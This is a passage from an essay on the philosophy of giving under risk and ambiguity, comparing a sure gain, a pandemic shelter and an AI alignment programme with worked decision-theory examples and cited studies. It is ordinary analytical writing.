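So this attitude favours certainty, but it counts against the shelter almost as heavily as against the alignment programme. The shelter has only a 2% chance of making a difference and would need a 14% chance to match the sure gain. Even an alignment programme that was certain to succeed would only tie with the sure gain, because there would still be a 90% chance that no AI catastrophe was coming. With the milder function r(p) = p^1.5, the shelter scores 0.14 and the programme 0.10.

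### What counts as a difference

Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, distinguish causing a good outcome from making the outcome better than it would otherwise have been. In one example, Abdullah and Jacinta both see a drowning child, and there is room for only one rescuer. Abdullah would do it better, but Jacinta jumps in first because she wants to be the one who helps. She causes a rescue, but the child would have been better off if she had let Abdullah do it. A donor who rushes to fund alignment work that another funder was about to fund makes the same mistake. Greaves and colleagues therefore measure a difference by comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the donor had done nothing, and the table above does the same.

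The table's scores also depend on the assumption that a gift makes a difference only if it reduces the harm from a catastrophe that actually happens. The scores change a lot if protection itself, or a lower chance of catastrophe, counts as a difference.

| What counts as a difference | Sure gain | Shelter | Alignment programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less harm from a catastrophe that happens | 1 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
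| Protection that works, needed or not | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| A lower chance of catastrophe, judged when the donor gives | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the second row, the shelter is certain to provide protection worth 0.02 × 50 = 1. The alignment programme has a 10% chance of removing a danger whose expected harm is 10, so it scores 0.1² × 10 = 0.1. In the third row, the chance of an AI catastrophe is based on the evidence the donor has when giving. The programme is certain to lower that chance from 10% to 9%, which is also worth 1.

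The second row is the best case for the shelter as the safe choice, since the shelter scores the same as the sure gain there and ten times as high as the programme. But a donor who relies on that row has to explain why bad luck in research should count against a gift when the absence of a pandemic doesn't. One possible answer is that people can inspect a working shelter, whereas failed research leaves nothing behind. A donor can reasonably care about that, though it doesn't affect how many people survive.

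### A conflict with wanting the world to be better

Greaves and colleagues argue that difference-making risk aversion can't be pure benevolence, which they define as preferring one thing to another exactly when it is better. Their main argument uses a principle called stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach at least one level.

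*A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) describes the principle as compatible with a very wide range of attitudes to risk. Someone who is cautious about the world as a whole can obey it, because improving a gamble's chances of reaching some level of value never makes it worse in their view.

In their example, a fair coin decides how good the world will be. The number x is a small bonus.

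| Value of the world | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 20 + x |

Both options guarantee a world worth at least 10 and give a 50% chance of one worth at least 20. Only B gives any chance of a world worth 20 + x, so B stochastically dominates A. Someone who cares only about how good the world is should choose B.

The numbers are different for a donor who looks at their own effect. Option A adds 10 whichever way the coin lands. Option B adds nothing on heads, because the world would have been worth 10 anyway, and 20 + x on tails. With r(p) = p², A scores 10 and B scores (20 + x)/4, so the donor chooses A unless x is at least 20. Greaves and colleagues put the limit on x at 2.5 for a donor whose utility is the square root of the difference they make, but that limit also works out at 20, so the conflict is larger than they suggest.

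This is a strong objection to the attitude as a general rule, but it doesn't count against the donor in the running example. Of the three options, only the sure gain guarantees a world worth at least 1. The shelter is more likely than the sure gain to produce a world worth at least 50 (90% against 88%), and the alignment programme is more likely to produce one worth at least 100 (89% against 88%). None of the three dominates another, so a donor can choose the sure gain without breaking the principle. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) proposes a general theory of choice based on stochastic dominance, which matters most for very small chances of very large benefits.

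A donor can also fix the rule. St Jules (2024), in *Better difference-making views*, suggests sorting each option's outcomes from worst to best before comparing them with those of doing nothing. In the coin example, doing nothing gives 0 and 10, A gives 10 and 20, and B gives 10 and 20 + x. B's worst outcome is 10 better than the worst outcome of doing nothing, and its best is 10 + x better, so B wins. In the running example, this change leaves every score the same, and the sure gain still scores far higher.

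The drawback is that the donor no longer measures the difference they would actually make. If the coin lands heads, B has added nothing, whatever the sorted list shows. St Jules accepts that this loses some of the original appeal.

### Using "doing nothing" as the baseline

St Jules's more basic complaint is that the rule gives inaction a special status. Suppose a donation doesn't affect the chance of a tornado but changes when one would strike. It has a 50% chance of causing a tornado that would not otherwise have happened and a 50% chance of preventing one that would have. If a tornado has a value of −1, a donor with r(p) = p² scores the donation at −1 + 0.25 × 2 = −0.5 and prefers not to donate. Almost any large project could have remote side effects like this, so the rule may advise against nearly everything.

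It also discourages people from changing plans. Suppose a foundation is about to fund the alignment programme, and the donor could persuade it with one phone call to buy the sure gain instead. The call has a 99% chance of making the world better by 1 and a 1% chance of stopping the programme from averting an AI catastrophe, which would leave the world 99 worse off. The call scores −99 + 0.99² × 100 = −0.99, so the donor shouldn't make it, even though they would buy the sure gain with their own money. A call to switch the foundation from the sure gain to the programme would also score −0.99, so the donor shouldn't make that one either.

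This shows that much of the rule's preference for certainty comes from the choice of baseline. The sure gain beats the programme by 1 to 0.01 when both are measured against doing nothing. If they are instead measured against each other, each looks 0.99 worse than the other, so they tie. St Jules tried something similar with a different model of risk aversion, comparing one life saved for certain with a one-in-a-million chance of saving a million. The gamble came out ahead when he used each option in turn as the baseline.

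A defender can reply that for someone deciding how to spend their own money, keeping it is a natural point of comparison. This seems fair for a private donor, but it is less convincing for a foundation that has to spend its budget on something.

### When many donors play safe

Greaves and colleagues' second argument is about groups. Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project, which saves two lives but does a small amount of harm, x, and a risky one, which saves either four lives or none. The two risky projects are linked so that exactly one of them will succeed. If both men choose the risky project, they are certain to save four lives in total. If both choose the safe one, they also save four lives but do 2x of harm, which is certainly worse.

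A donor who dislikes risk in their own effect may still choose the safe project. With r(p) = p², the risky project scores 0.25 × 4 = 1, so each man prefers the safe one if the harm is equivalent to less than one life. With harm just below that limit, together they do the equivalent of saving just over two lives when they could have saved four. Greaves and colleagues call this collective defeat. Sorting the outcomes first doesn't prevent it.

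The risky projects don't have to be linked so neatly, and can even be independent. Suppose 100,000 donors each choose between a sure benefit of 1 and a 1% chance of 120. With r(p) = p², each donor values the gamble at 0.012 and takes the sure 1, for a total of 100,000. If they all gambled, about 1,000 would succeed, for a total of about 120,000. The standard deviation of that total is about 3,800, so the chance of it falling below 100,000 is less than one in ten million. Because each donor avoids the risk of achieving nothing, the group almost certainly achieves less than it would by gambling, and on average about a sixth less.

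Well-meaning people can also fail as a group for ordinary reasons, as two friends who can't communicate may go to different restaurants. Greaves and colleagues set aside failures caused by mistaken or conflicting beliefs and prove that the remaining failures can't occur if everyone maximises the expected value of the same good. However, they give a case in which such a failure does occur between two people who care only about the world but differ in how much they dislike risk. They admit that their argument isn't conclusive, because someone might say that benevolence doesn't guarantee good results for groups.

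Considering the group's total has a more practical limit for catastrophes. The 100,000 gambles average out because they are independent, whereas grants to alignment research are not. If all the gambles succeed or fail together, the average total is still 120,000, but there is a 99% chance that the group achieves nothing. The group then faces much the same risk as each member, so considering the group doesn't remove the reason to hesitate.

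Buchak asks whether charitable giving is an individual or a collective enterprise. On the individual view, a donor treats what everyone else gives as fixed and asks what their own money adds. On the collective view, a donor asks what all donors should do with their combined money. *Counterfactual Giving* shows how small an individual's share is. Americans gave $557 billion to charity in 2023, and a typical lawyer who donated a year's salary would have changed that total by less than one three-millionth.

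The collective view helps the alignment programme, but not enough to match the sure gain. Suppose ten donors could together pay for research that was certain to remove the AI danger. They would make a difference in 10% of cases, so with r(p) = p² their joint score would be 0.1² × 100 = 1, while ten sure gains would score 10. The programme now scores a tenth as much as the sure gain, up from a hundredth. To close the gap much further, the group would have to spread its money over many unrelated dangers, or include gifts of every kind, most of which have nothing to do with catastrophes.

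Greaves and colleagues argue that Rio and Renzo would avoid the problem if they cared about the difference they make together, but that it is then hard to say why the group should include only two people. If the group grows to include everyone, the donor is close to caring about the world as a whole.

### Why a donor might care anyway

Many people keep the preference even after hearing these arguments. Greaves and colleagues suspect that the preference comes from wanting a meaningful life. Someone whose donations save hundreds of children has done something significant, while someone who gives the same amount to prevent an extinction that was never going to happen may feel that the sacrifice was for nothing.

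They think this reason undermines itself. If giving is supposed to make life meaningful because it is benevolent, it seems odd to look for that meaning in a preference that conflicts with benevolence. They call the result a "semi-egoistic halfway house". The criticism works against donors who say they only want to do the most good, but it has less force against a donor who openly wants both a better world and a part in improving it, and is willing to give up some of the first for the second.

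People may also want other people's money to make a difference. Suppose a philanthropist moves millions of dollars from malnourished children to farmed insects, believing there is a 1% chance that insects can feel anything. Observers might object that the money will almost certainly help nobody, even though the gift doesn't make their own lives any less meaningful. They may believe that actually causing something good matters more than making it more likely. People judge a drunk driver who kills a child more harshly than one who gets home safely by luck, and they might judge good deeds similarly. But many philosophers think the two drivers are equally to blame, and a donor who agrees has no reason to treat a gift differently because of how things happen to turn out.

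Not everyone has this preference. In *Counterfactual Giving*, a philosopher reports preferring a guaranteed decent retirement to a 70% chance of one twice as good and a 30% chance of none, but would take the gamble with a lifetime's donations. With r(p) = p², the gamble would score 0.7² × 2 = 0.98, compared with 1 for the guaranteed option, so a donor with that function would narrowly refuse it.

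### Applying the attitude to real causes

Laura Duffy wrote two reports in 2023 for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, that apply these ideas to actual charities. The first uses four models of risk aversion. One is Buchak's rule applied to the world as a whole, and the other three concern the donor's own effect:

- One applies Buchak's rule to the difference a gift makes, as in the running example.
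- Another, called weighted linear utility, gives extra weight to a bad result in proportion to how bad it is, rather than according to its rank.
- The third counts a lower chance of catastrophe as a difference in itself, but gives extra weight to the most pessimistic estimates of how far the chance has changed.

Duffy compared the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes mosquito nets, with several other projects. Two were hypothetical projects to reduce existential risk, a cautious one and one that had a higher expected value but was less likely to work and more likely to do harm. She ran the calculations for each twice, once assuming that its benefits last 100 to 1,000 years and once assuming 10,000 to 100,000 years.

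The table gives some of her results in powers of ten. A score of 3 means $1,000 produces at least 1,000 units of benefit, and a negative score means the project is worse than doing nothing. The units differ between columns, so scores are best compared within a column.

| Project | Expected value | Difference made, moderate aversion | Change in probability, higher aversion | Whole world, moderate aversion |
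|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier project, long benefits | 5 | −5 | −5 | 4 |
| Cautious project, long benefits | 4 | −3 | 4 | 3 |
| Riskier project, shorter benefits | 3 | −3 | −3 | 2 |
| Cautious project, shorter benefits | 2 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Malaria nets | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The project with the highest expected value does worst in both middle columns. The cautious projects do well if lowering the probability of a catastrophe counts as making a difference, but badly if only averting one counts. Under risk aversion about the whole world, all four projects do at least as well as the nets.

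Duffy measures the degree of aversion by what chance of saving 1,000 people a donor would require before giving up saving 10 for certain. By expected value, a 1% chance is as good as the sure thing. She finds that a donor who would require at least 3% should not give to any of the existential risk projects she studied. Many people would probably require more than that. A donor with the function r(p) = p² would require 10%, while an exponent of about 1.3 corresponds to 3%.

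In the running example, such a donor would merely prefer the sure gain. But Duffy's projects can also do harm, so their value can be negative. Suppose a project has a 1.1% chance of adding 100 and a 0.9% chance of subtracting 50, for an expected value of 0.65. With very mild risk aversion, r(p) = p^1.2, the chance of gain counts for 0.45 and the chance of loss for −0.54, so the donor should keep the money. Risk aversion gives a small chance of success less weight and an equally small chance of harm slightly more.

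The same effect appears within global health. In Duffy's model, campaigns for road safety laws in poor countries had about the same expected value as malaria nets, but only about a 24% chance of succeeding. Low to moderate aversion to having no effect at least halved their value relative to the nets. A donor with this attitude is therefore choosing reliable projects over unreliable ones, whatever the cause area.

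### Twelve projects against malaria nets

In a second report, Duffy asks whether reducing existential risk is worth paying for if one counts only people who live in the next 120 to 180 years. Duffy describes twelve imaginary projects that cost $100 million each. They differ in their chance of having any effect, the chance that the effect is good, how much harm they do if it isn't, and how much risk they remove if they succeed. Five of them show the range.

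| Project | Chance of any effect | Chance that an effect is good | Basis points per billion dollars if it succeeds | Average basis points per billion dollars | Healthy life-years per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 55% | 0.5 to 5 | 0.2 | 13 |
| 4 | 90% | 90% | 0.5 to 5 | 1.6 | 188 |
| 7 | 90% | 90% | 5 to 15 | 7.2 | 844 |
| 9 | 20% | 55% | 50 to 150 | 6.9 | 806 |
| 11 | 90% | 90% | 500 to 1,000 | 567 | 67,125 |
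| Malaria nets | | | | | 19.1 |

By expected value, a project that removes more than about 1.5 basis points of risk per billion dollars is more than ten times as good as malaria nets. This threshold comes from a rough calculation in which eight billion people living for 150 years make 1.2 trillion life-years. Removing 1.5 basis points (0.015%) of risk saves 180 million of those life-years. For a billion dollars, that is 180 life-years per $1,000, compared with 19.1 for the nets.

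Projects 7 and 9 have almost equal expected value, but a donor who wants to make a difference should treat them very differently. If project 9 has any effect, there is a 45% chance that it raises the risk. Every project with that chance of backfiring became worse than doing nothing under even slight aversion. Project 7 stayed worth funding under small to moderate aversion, although low levels brought most of the plausible projects of its kind within a factor of ten of the nets. Project 7 would reduce the chance of catastrophe by only about 1 in 14,000, so even its donors could be almost sure that it would not prevent one.

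The threshold doesn't suit bunkers, because it assumes that averting extinction saves everyone alive. Suppose a bunker keeps 1,000 people alive and their numbers double every 30 years. Over 150 years they would live about 1.3 million life-years, roughly a millionth of what preventing the catastrophe would save. Someone who cares only about the next few generations has almost no reason to pay for such a bunker, even if it is certain to work. Cheaper shelters that protected millions of people in their homes would do much better by this measure.

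Researchers have measured what malaria nets do, but nobody has measured how often a $100 million existential risk project lowers the risk of extinction, or how often it backfires. Duffy chose the 20% and 90% chances that a project has an effect, and the 55% and 90% chances that the effect is good, to represent a range of opinions. She also assumed that every project does more good than harm on average, and that harm is never larger than the benefit of success. Both assumptions favour the existential risk projects.

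She considers projects 10 to 12 implausible. These remove between 55 and 567 basis points per billion dollars on average. Sempere's middle estimate for AI safety research is 37, which is lower but still about five times project 7's figure. A donor who accepts his estimate would expect alignment research to save over 200 times as many life-years per dollar as nets. That donor could still refuse to fund it if their main worry is the chance of doing nothing or making things worse, because a higher expected value does little to address that worry.

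## Unknown probabilities and the chance of doing harm

Duffy assumed the figures for how often projects work and how often they backfire, and many donors distrust a comparison built on such figures, whatever they think about risk. Ambiguity aversion means rating an option lower because one knows its probabilities only as a range. Supporters of shelters may have this in mind when they say nobody can be certain an approach to AI safety will work.

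### Ellsberg's urns

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described two urns. One holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. The other holds 100 balls, each red or black, in unknown proportions. When offered £100 for drawing a ball of a given colour, many people would rather draw from the urn with the known mixture, whichever colour wins.

No single estimate of the unknown mixture can explain this. Someone who avoids the unknown urn when red wins seems to think that fewer than half its balls are red. If they also avoid it when black wins, they seem to think that fewer than half are black, which can't both be true. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa replied that one can choose the colour by tossing a coin, which gives a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains. This works only when there are two opposite bets, and a donor doesn't have them, because no project would save half the world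 if the pandemic didn't happen.

A rule called α-maximin allows for this attitude. It calculates the expected value under every probability in the range, then combines the best and worst results:

value = α × (highest expected value) + (1 − α) × (lowest expected value)

An α below 0.5 expresses ambiguity aversion. With α = 0.25, a bet on the unknown urn is worth 0.25 × £100 + 0.75 × £0 = £25, against £50 for the known one. In the umbrella case where the chance of rain was between 0.4 and 0.7, leaving the umbrella at home was worth between 3 and 6. With the same α, the rule gives this option a value of 3.75, so the walker should take the umbrella, which is worth a sure 5.

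### When the steady benefit comes first

Buchak used this rule to compare her three kinds of programme when all have the same expected value. Suppose existential insurance and the lottery ticket each change the chance of their event by about one percentage point, but the exact change could be anything from 0 to 2 points. Each of these two programmes then adds between 0 and 2 to expected value. With α = 0.25, each is worth 0.5, while the steady increase is still worth 1.

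So ambiguity aversion can rank the steady increase first, which no degree of risk aversion did in her comparison. The ambiguity-averse rule doesn't distinguish insurance from the lottery ticket, because it works with expected values and ignores whether a benefit comes in a bad world or a good one.

If a donor dislikes both risk and ambiguity, one attitude favours insurance and the other counts against it. With r(p) = p² and the same assumed probabilities as before, insurance scores 0.96 and the steady increase scores 1.00. If the unknown change lies between 0.5 and 1.5 points, insurance scores 1.43 and comes first again. The donor therefore can't rank the programmes without some idea of how wide the range is.

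### Doubt about the danger and doubt about the project

In Buchak's comparison, the donor doesn't know how well the programme works. With a shelter, the danger itself may be the larger unknown, and this can have the opposite effect.

Suppose the pandemic in the running example has a probability between 0.2% and 3.8%, instead of exactly 2%. The shelter then adds between 0.1 and 1.9. With α = 0.25, a donor who considers only the difference they make values the shelter at 0.25 × 1.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.55.

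A donor who looks at the whole world compares its value with and without the shelter:

- Without it, the world is worth between 86.2 and 89.8, which gives 0.25 × 89.8 + 0.75 × 86.2 = 87.1.
- With it, the world is worth between 88.1 and 89.9, which gives 0.25 × 89.9 + 0.75 × 88.1 = 88.55.

This donor values the shelter at 1.45, more than the sure gain. The shelter adds most when the pandemic is most likely, so it makes the world's prospects depend less on the pandemic's unknown probability.

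Now suppose the AI danger is exactly 10%, but the alignment programme's chance of success lies between 0 and 20%. The programme adds between 0 and 2, and both donors value it at 0.5. The world was worth exactly 88 without the programme, so the programme introduces ambiguity where there was none.

The table adds three more cases. The sure gain is worth 1 in all of them.

| Project and what is unknown | Value to a donor judging their own difference | Value to a donor judging the whole world |
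|---|---|---|
| Shelter: pandemic's chance, 0.2% to 3.8% | 0.55 | 1.45 |
| Shelter: the same, and it works 50% to 100% of the time | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Alignment: chance of success, 0 to 20% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Alignment: AI danger, 1% to 19% | 0.55 | 1.45 |
| Alignment: both of these | 0.95 | 0.05 |

When only the danger is unknown, the alignment programme scores the same as the shelter, so a project's advantage as a hedge comes from knowing that it works, not from its being a shelter. If the AI danger and the programme's effectiveness are both unknown, a donor who cares about the whole world has almost no reason to fund the programme, because in the worst case the danger is 19% and the programme cannot succeed. A donor who judges by the difference they make gives the programme 0.95, because the best case, a 19% danger and a 20% chance of success, is worth 3.8.

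This supports the shelter, but only if the worst case for alignment is complete failure. If the chance of success lies between 5% and 15% instead, the value of 0.05 rises to 0.75, about the same as for a shelter that may work only half the time.

### Insurance and prevention

Alary, Gollier and Treich (2013) reached a similar result for households in *The Effect of Ambiguity Aversion on Insurance and Self-protection*. They found that ambiguity aversion raises spending to make a loss less severe but may lower spending to make it less likely. They used a different model of ambiguity aversion and assumed that only the chance of one particular bad event was unknown.

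The earlier fire example shows why. Suppose a fire would cost the household £50,000, and the chance of one is between 5% and 15% instead of exactly 10%. With α = 0.25, the household acts as though the chance were 12.5%. The sprinklers, which cost £2,000 and reduce the damage by £20,000, then save £20,000 × 12.5% = £2,500, so they are worth buying. New wiring that cuts the chance of a fire by four percentage points, whatever that chance was, saves £50,000 × 4% = £2,000, which just covers its cost. The household's pessimism makes the sprinklers more valuable but not the wiring. Alary and colleagues find that the wiring can even become less attractive, because paying for it hurts most if the house burns down anyway, and the household now thinks that more likely.

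The wiring might instead cut the chance of a fire by 40%, whatever that chance was. It would then save 40% × 12.5% × £50,000 = £2,500, the same as the sprinklers. Alary and colleagues cite a proof by Arthur Snow that, when prevention works proportionally, ambiguity aversion raises spending on it. The alignment programme in the running example works proportionally, since on average it removes a tenth of the AI danger, however large that danger is.

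Alignment research might succeed mostly when the problem is easy, in which case it would remove the smallest share of the danger when the danger is greatest. Alary and colleagues show that ambiguity aversion lowers spending on prevention when the effort widens the range of possible probabilities, as alignment research could do here. A donor would need to know whether research helps in the hard scenarios, which experiments on today's models can't yet show.

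*The Impact of Ambiguity Prudence on Insurance and Prevention* derives conditions under which ambiguity aversion raises spending on both insurance and prevention when people must act before they learn how things turn out, as donors do. But *Do You Trust Your Insurer?* finds that ambiguity-averse customers buy less insurance if they don't know how likely the insurer is to pay a valid claim. A shelter that nobody has tested under realistic conditions poses a similar problem, because donors don't know how likely it is to work.

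### Whether shelters are less ambiguous

A shelter's engineering is much better understood than the danger it addresses, as the 200-fold gap between the superforecasters' and Ord's pandemic estimates showed.

Denkenberger and colleagues built a model to compare resilient foods with AI safety, and it gives a rough idea of where the uncertainty is. The ranges below are the 5th to 95th percentiles from the survey version of the model.

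| Input | Range | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year of full-scale nuclear war | 0.006% to 2% | 330 |
| Share of the war's long-term harm that preparing foods would prevent | 3% to 90% | 30 |
| Chance of an AI catastrophe, estimated directly | 0.8% to 20% | 25 |
| Share of bad AI scenarios averted by doubling safety work | 0.1% to 10% | 100 |

For foods, the danger is more uncertain than the effect of the work, while the reverse is true for AI safety. Sandberg's inputs for foods show the same pattern, since the chance of war has a 75-fold range and the share of harm prevented has a fivefold range. If shelters are like foods in this respect, an ambiguity-averse donor who cares about the whole world has some reason to prefer them. A donor who cares about the difference they make themselves does not, because any doubt about whether the shelter will help counts against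 it.

Protection is not clearly the less ambiguous choice. In the survey version, the estimated value of a dollar spent on foods varied about 1,000-fold, compared with 500-fold for AI safety. With Sandberg's inputs, the estimate for foods varied only 30-fold. Which choice looks less ambiguous therefore depends on who supplied the ranges, and an expert who gives a narrow range may be overconfident.

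### How protection could make a catastrophe more likely

A project could also increase the danger it is meant to reduce, because people may take more risks when something protects them from the consequences. Economists call this moral hazard. For example, governments that expected their citizens to survive a nuclear winter might keep larger arsenals, and a group that owned a shelter might be more willing to release a pathogen.

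Denkenberger and colleagues estimated the size of this effect from the Cold War. When scientists predicted that smoke from burning cities would cause a nuclear winter, the expected death toll of a full-scale war rose roughly tenfold, from hundreds of millions to billions. Mikhail Gorbachev later said these studies were one reason the Soviet Union reduced its arsenal. Stockpiles fell by about 20% before the Cold War ended. The weapons removed would have hit less populated targets, so the damage a war could do fell by perhaps 10%.

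Denkenberger and colleagues divided this 10% fall by a 1,000% rise in expected harm to get an elasticity of about 0.01, meaning that a 1% change in the harm people expect from a war changes the arsenals' destructive power by about 0.01% in the opposite direction. They concluded that moral hazard would cancel about 1% of the benefit of resilient foods.

Percentages are misleading for a change as large as tenfold. With logarithms, which treat a tenfold rise and a tenfold fall as equal in size, the elasticity is about 0.05, so a plan that prevents 30% of the harm loses about 4% of its benefit. That loss happens to match the average Denkenberger and colleagues used in the survey version, which they raised to allow for errors in the model. Sandberg used 0.4%, because the Soviet Union was also running out of money. Even the highest of these figures would hardly change the case for resilient foods.

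But the estimate rests on a single episode and may not apply to shelters. The foods would mostly help people in countries that were not targets, and leaders deciding whether to start a war would probably give those people little thought. A bunker that protected the leaders might affect their decision much more.

In the running example, the shelter saves half of what a pandemic would destroy, so it does more good than harm unless moral hazard raises the pandemic's chance from 2% to 4% or more. More generally, a project that prevents a share s of the expected loss from a danger breaks even if it multiplies the chance of that danger by 1 / (1 − s). For a bunker that saved only 1% of the world's value, a rise from 2% to about 2.02% would cancel the benefit.

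### How safety research could make AI more dangerous

The same formula gives the alignment programme a much smaller margin. On average it removes a tenth of the AI danger, so it would have no net benefit if it also raised that danger by a ninth, from 10% to 11.1%.

Safety research could do harm by speeding up AI development, which would leave less time to solve the remaining problems. Researchers concerned with safety helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. OpenAI later used it to build ChatGPT, whose success drew a lot of money into the industry. One can reply that companies would have found the method anyway, and that it made their models easier to direct. Nobody can observe what would have happened without it, so it is hard to say which effect was larger.

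Automated research may make the problem worse. An AI agent that can propose and test ways to make a model more honest could probably also look for ways to make it better at programming. A donor can reduce the danger by funding work with few commercial uses, such as tests for deception, but developers may then have less reason to adopt the results.

Denkenberger and colleagues thought that net harm was unlikely for both resilient foods and AI safety. They saw no obvious reason why one would be more prone to it than the other, so their model covers only cases in which both do good. But the running example suggests that a project that usually fails is more prone to net harm, because side effects of a given relative size do more damage to it.

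Suppose the alignment programme could have any effect from raising the AI danger by 10% to reducing it by 30%. The midpoint is still the original 10% reduction, but a donor with α = 0.25 now values the programme at 0.25 × 3 − 0.75 × 1 = 0. If the shelter might raise the pandemic's chance by up to half, it still adds between 0.5 and 1, and the same donor values it at about 0.63. Dependable protection therefore has an advantage here, provided that it protects enough people to matter.

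### Cluelessness

All these calculations assume that the donor can list a project's important effects. The philosopher Hilary Greaves has examined the worry that nobody can. Even a small act changes who meets whom and which children are born, and the consequences continue for centuries. She thinks such effects mostly don't undermine the calculations, because we have no more reason to expect good ones than bad ones. The difficult cases are those where we have real reasons to expect both good and bad effects and no way to weigh them. We may then be clueless, meaning that we can't say whether an action's total effect is good or bad.

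Andreas Mogensen illustrated this with a choice between malaria nets and a charity that grants wishes to seriously ill children. Nets save lives, but a larger population might speed up economic progress or use up scarce resources. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, put numbers on the example:

- Nets are worth 10 to the child they save, and a granted wish is worth 1 to the child who receives it.
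- The future is worth −100 if resources run out and 50 if they don't.
- The chance that resources run out is 30% if the donor grants the wish, and somewhere between 30% and 80% if the donor buys nets.

The wish is then worth 1 + 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 50 = 6. The nets are worth between −60 and 15. Kollin and colleagues count one option as better only if it does at least as well under every probability in the range and better under some. By that standard neither option is better, so a donor who cares only about consequences may choose either. But with α = 0.25, the nets are worth −41, so an ambiguity-averse donor should grant the wish.

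Cluelessness is a problem for the shelter too. If the only unknown is the pandemic's chance, the shelter is better than doing nothing at every probability in the range. But it adds between 0.1 and 1.9, and the sure gain falls within that range, so the shelter is neither better nor worse than the sure gain. Once the donor also considers moral hazard and the kind of society survivors might build, it may be unclear whether the shelter is better even than doing nothing.

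Greaves and William MacAskill, another philosopher, doubt that the problem is this severe for AI. They don't think any reasonable range includes a probability so low that $100 spent on reducing AI risk saves only 0.001 lives on average. Kollin and colleagues reply that this is overconfident. We may know that extinction would be bad without knowing whether a particular project makes it less likely. Research on new pathogens, though meant to prevent pandemics, could help somebody build a weapon, and publicity about a danger could give someone the idea of causing it. There are also possibilities that nobody has thought of, and no principled way to assign them a combined probability.

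The reply gives a convincing reason to avoid precise figures, but it doesn't show that every range must include harm. For some safety work, it is much easier to identify how the work could help than how it could backfire, and a donor may reasonably treat that as evidence that it will help. If unknown possibilities alone made it unclear whether safety work does more good than harm, they would make it unclear for malaria nets too.

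### Setting aside the effects one cannot judge

Most people still think the donor should buy the nets. Kollin and colleagues try to justify this with a rule they call bracketing, under which one sets aside the people for whom one can't tell which option is better and chooses what is best for the rest. In their example this means ignoring the future and comparing the two children, so the nets are better by 10 to 1.

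A simple version of the rule goes badly wrong. Suppose three people's benefits depend on an event whose probability is completely unknown.

| | Benefits if the event happens | Benefits if it doesn't | Total either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 1, 10, 0 | 1, 0, 10 | 11 |
| Option B | 0, 0, 20 | 0, 20, 0 | 20 |

For the second and third person, nobody can say which option is better. If the donor sets both aside, only the first person remains, and A wins even though B is certain to do more good. Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer a version that uses the largest groups of people for whom the comparison is clear. Here the comparison is clear for all three people together, so B wins.

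Even this version can lead a donor to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because each comparison sets aside different people. The donor might then pay a little for each swap and end up with a slightly worse version of what they started with. Kollin and colleagues avoid this by having the donor plan all the choices together and rule out any plan that conflicts with a clear comparison. They admit that this may not handle every case well, especially when the donor could gather more information first.

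Another objection draws on the philosopher Brian Hedden's work on comparisons with no clear answer. Such a comparison isn't a tie, so a small reason on one side need not settle it. Kollin and colleagues reply that the objection assumes the view they reject. But a donor who sets aside future generations acts as though the choice made no difference to them, while believing it may matter enormously.

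Kollin and colleagues think their rule favours helping people in the near future, which would usually mean choosing the sure gain. Because the rule tends to set aside later generations, it does little to justify bunkers but could support cheap shelters for people alive today. It could also support alignment research, since an AI catastrophe could kill everyone now living, but only if the donor can tell that the research lowers the danger.

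The result can depend on a very small change in the range. Suppose a bunker for 1,000 people has a 2% chance of being needed, so it saves 20 lives on average. If an alignment project lowers the chance that all eight billion people die by between 0.001 and 1 percentage points, it saves between 80,000 and 80 million lives on average, and bracketing favours it. If the project might instead raise that chance by 0.01 points at worst, it could cause 800,000 deaths on average. The donor can no longer say whether the project is good for people outside the bunker, so bracketing favours the bunker and its 20 lives. An ambiguity-averse donor with α = 0.25 would still value the project at about 19 million lives.

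## Very small chances of very large benefits

The projects compared so far change the chance of a catastrophe by around a percentage point, but few donors can pay for a whole project. If a project removes one basis point of risk per billion dollars, a gift of $5,000 lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 2 billion. In the running example, where each catastrophe project costs $10 billion, the same gift pays for one two-millionth of either project. It has a 1 in 100 million chance of making a difference if it goes to the shelter, and a 1 in 200 million chance if it goes to the alignment programme.

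Under the expected value rule, these chances count in full. A 5 in 10 billion chance of saving eight billion people is worth as much as saving four people for certain. Many donors find this hard to accept, since the gift will almost certainly achieve nothing. But donors who discount the chance because it is tiny need a rule for when a chance is too small to count, and such rules are hard to state. The opposite view, which philosophers call fanaticism, holds that for any sure good, however large, and any probability, however small, a large enough good at that probability is better.

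### How a series of good trades leads to fanaticism

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives a 99.9% chance of ten years, then keeps offering swaps that each multiply the years by ten and the chance by 0.999. Each swap seems worth taking, but after 50,000 of them the person has less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of living through the night.

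The argument also works with fewer, larger trades. Suppose a donor can save one life for certain, and each trade multiplies the number of lives by ten but lowers the chance of saving them by 1% of its current level. The first trade gives a 99% chance of saving 10 people, and the second a 98.01% chance of saving 100. After 1,000 trades, the chance is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. After 2,131 trades, it is about 5 in 10 billion, the same as for the $5,000 gift.

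Beckstead and Thomas show that every way of ranking such gambles has one of three unwelcome features:

- recklessness, which is nearly the same as fanaticism: the donor takes every trade and prefers the last gamble to the sure good;
- timidity: at some point the donor refuses a trade, however much larger the new benefit is and however little the chance falls;
- intransitivity: each gamble is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first.

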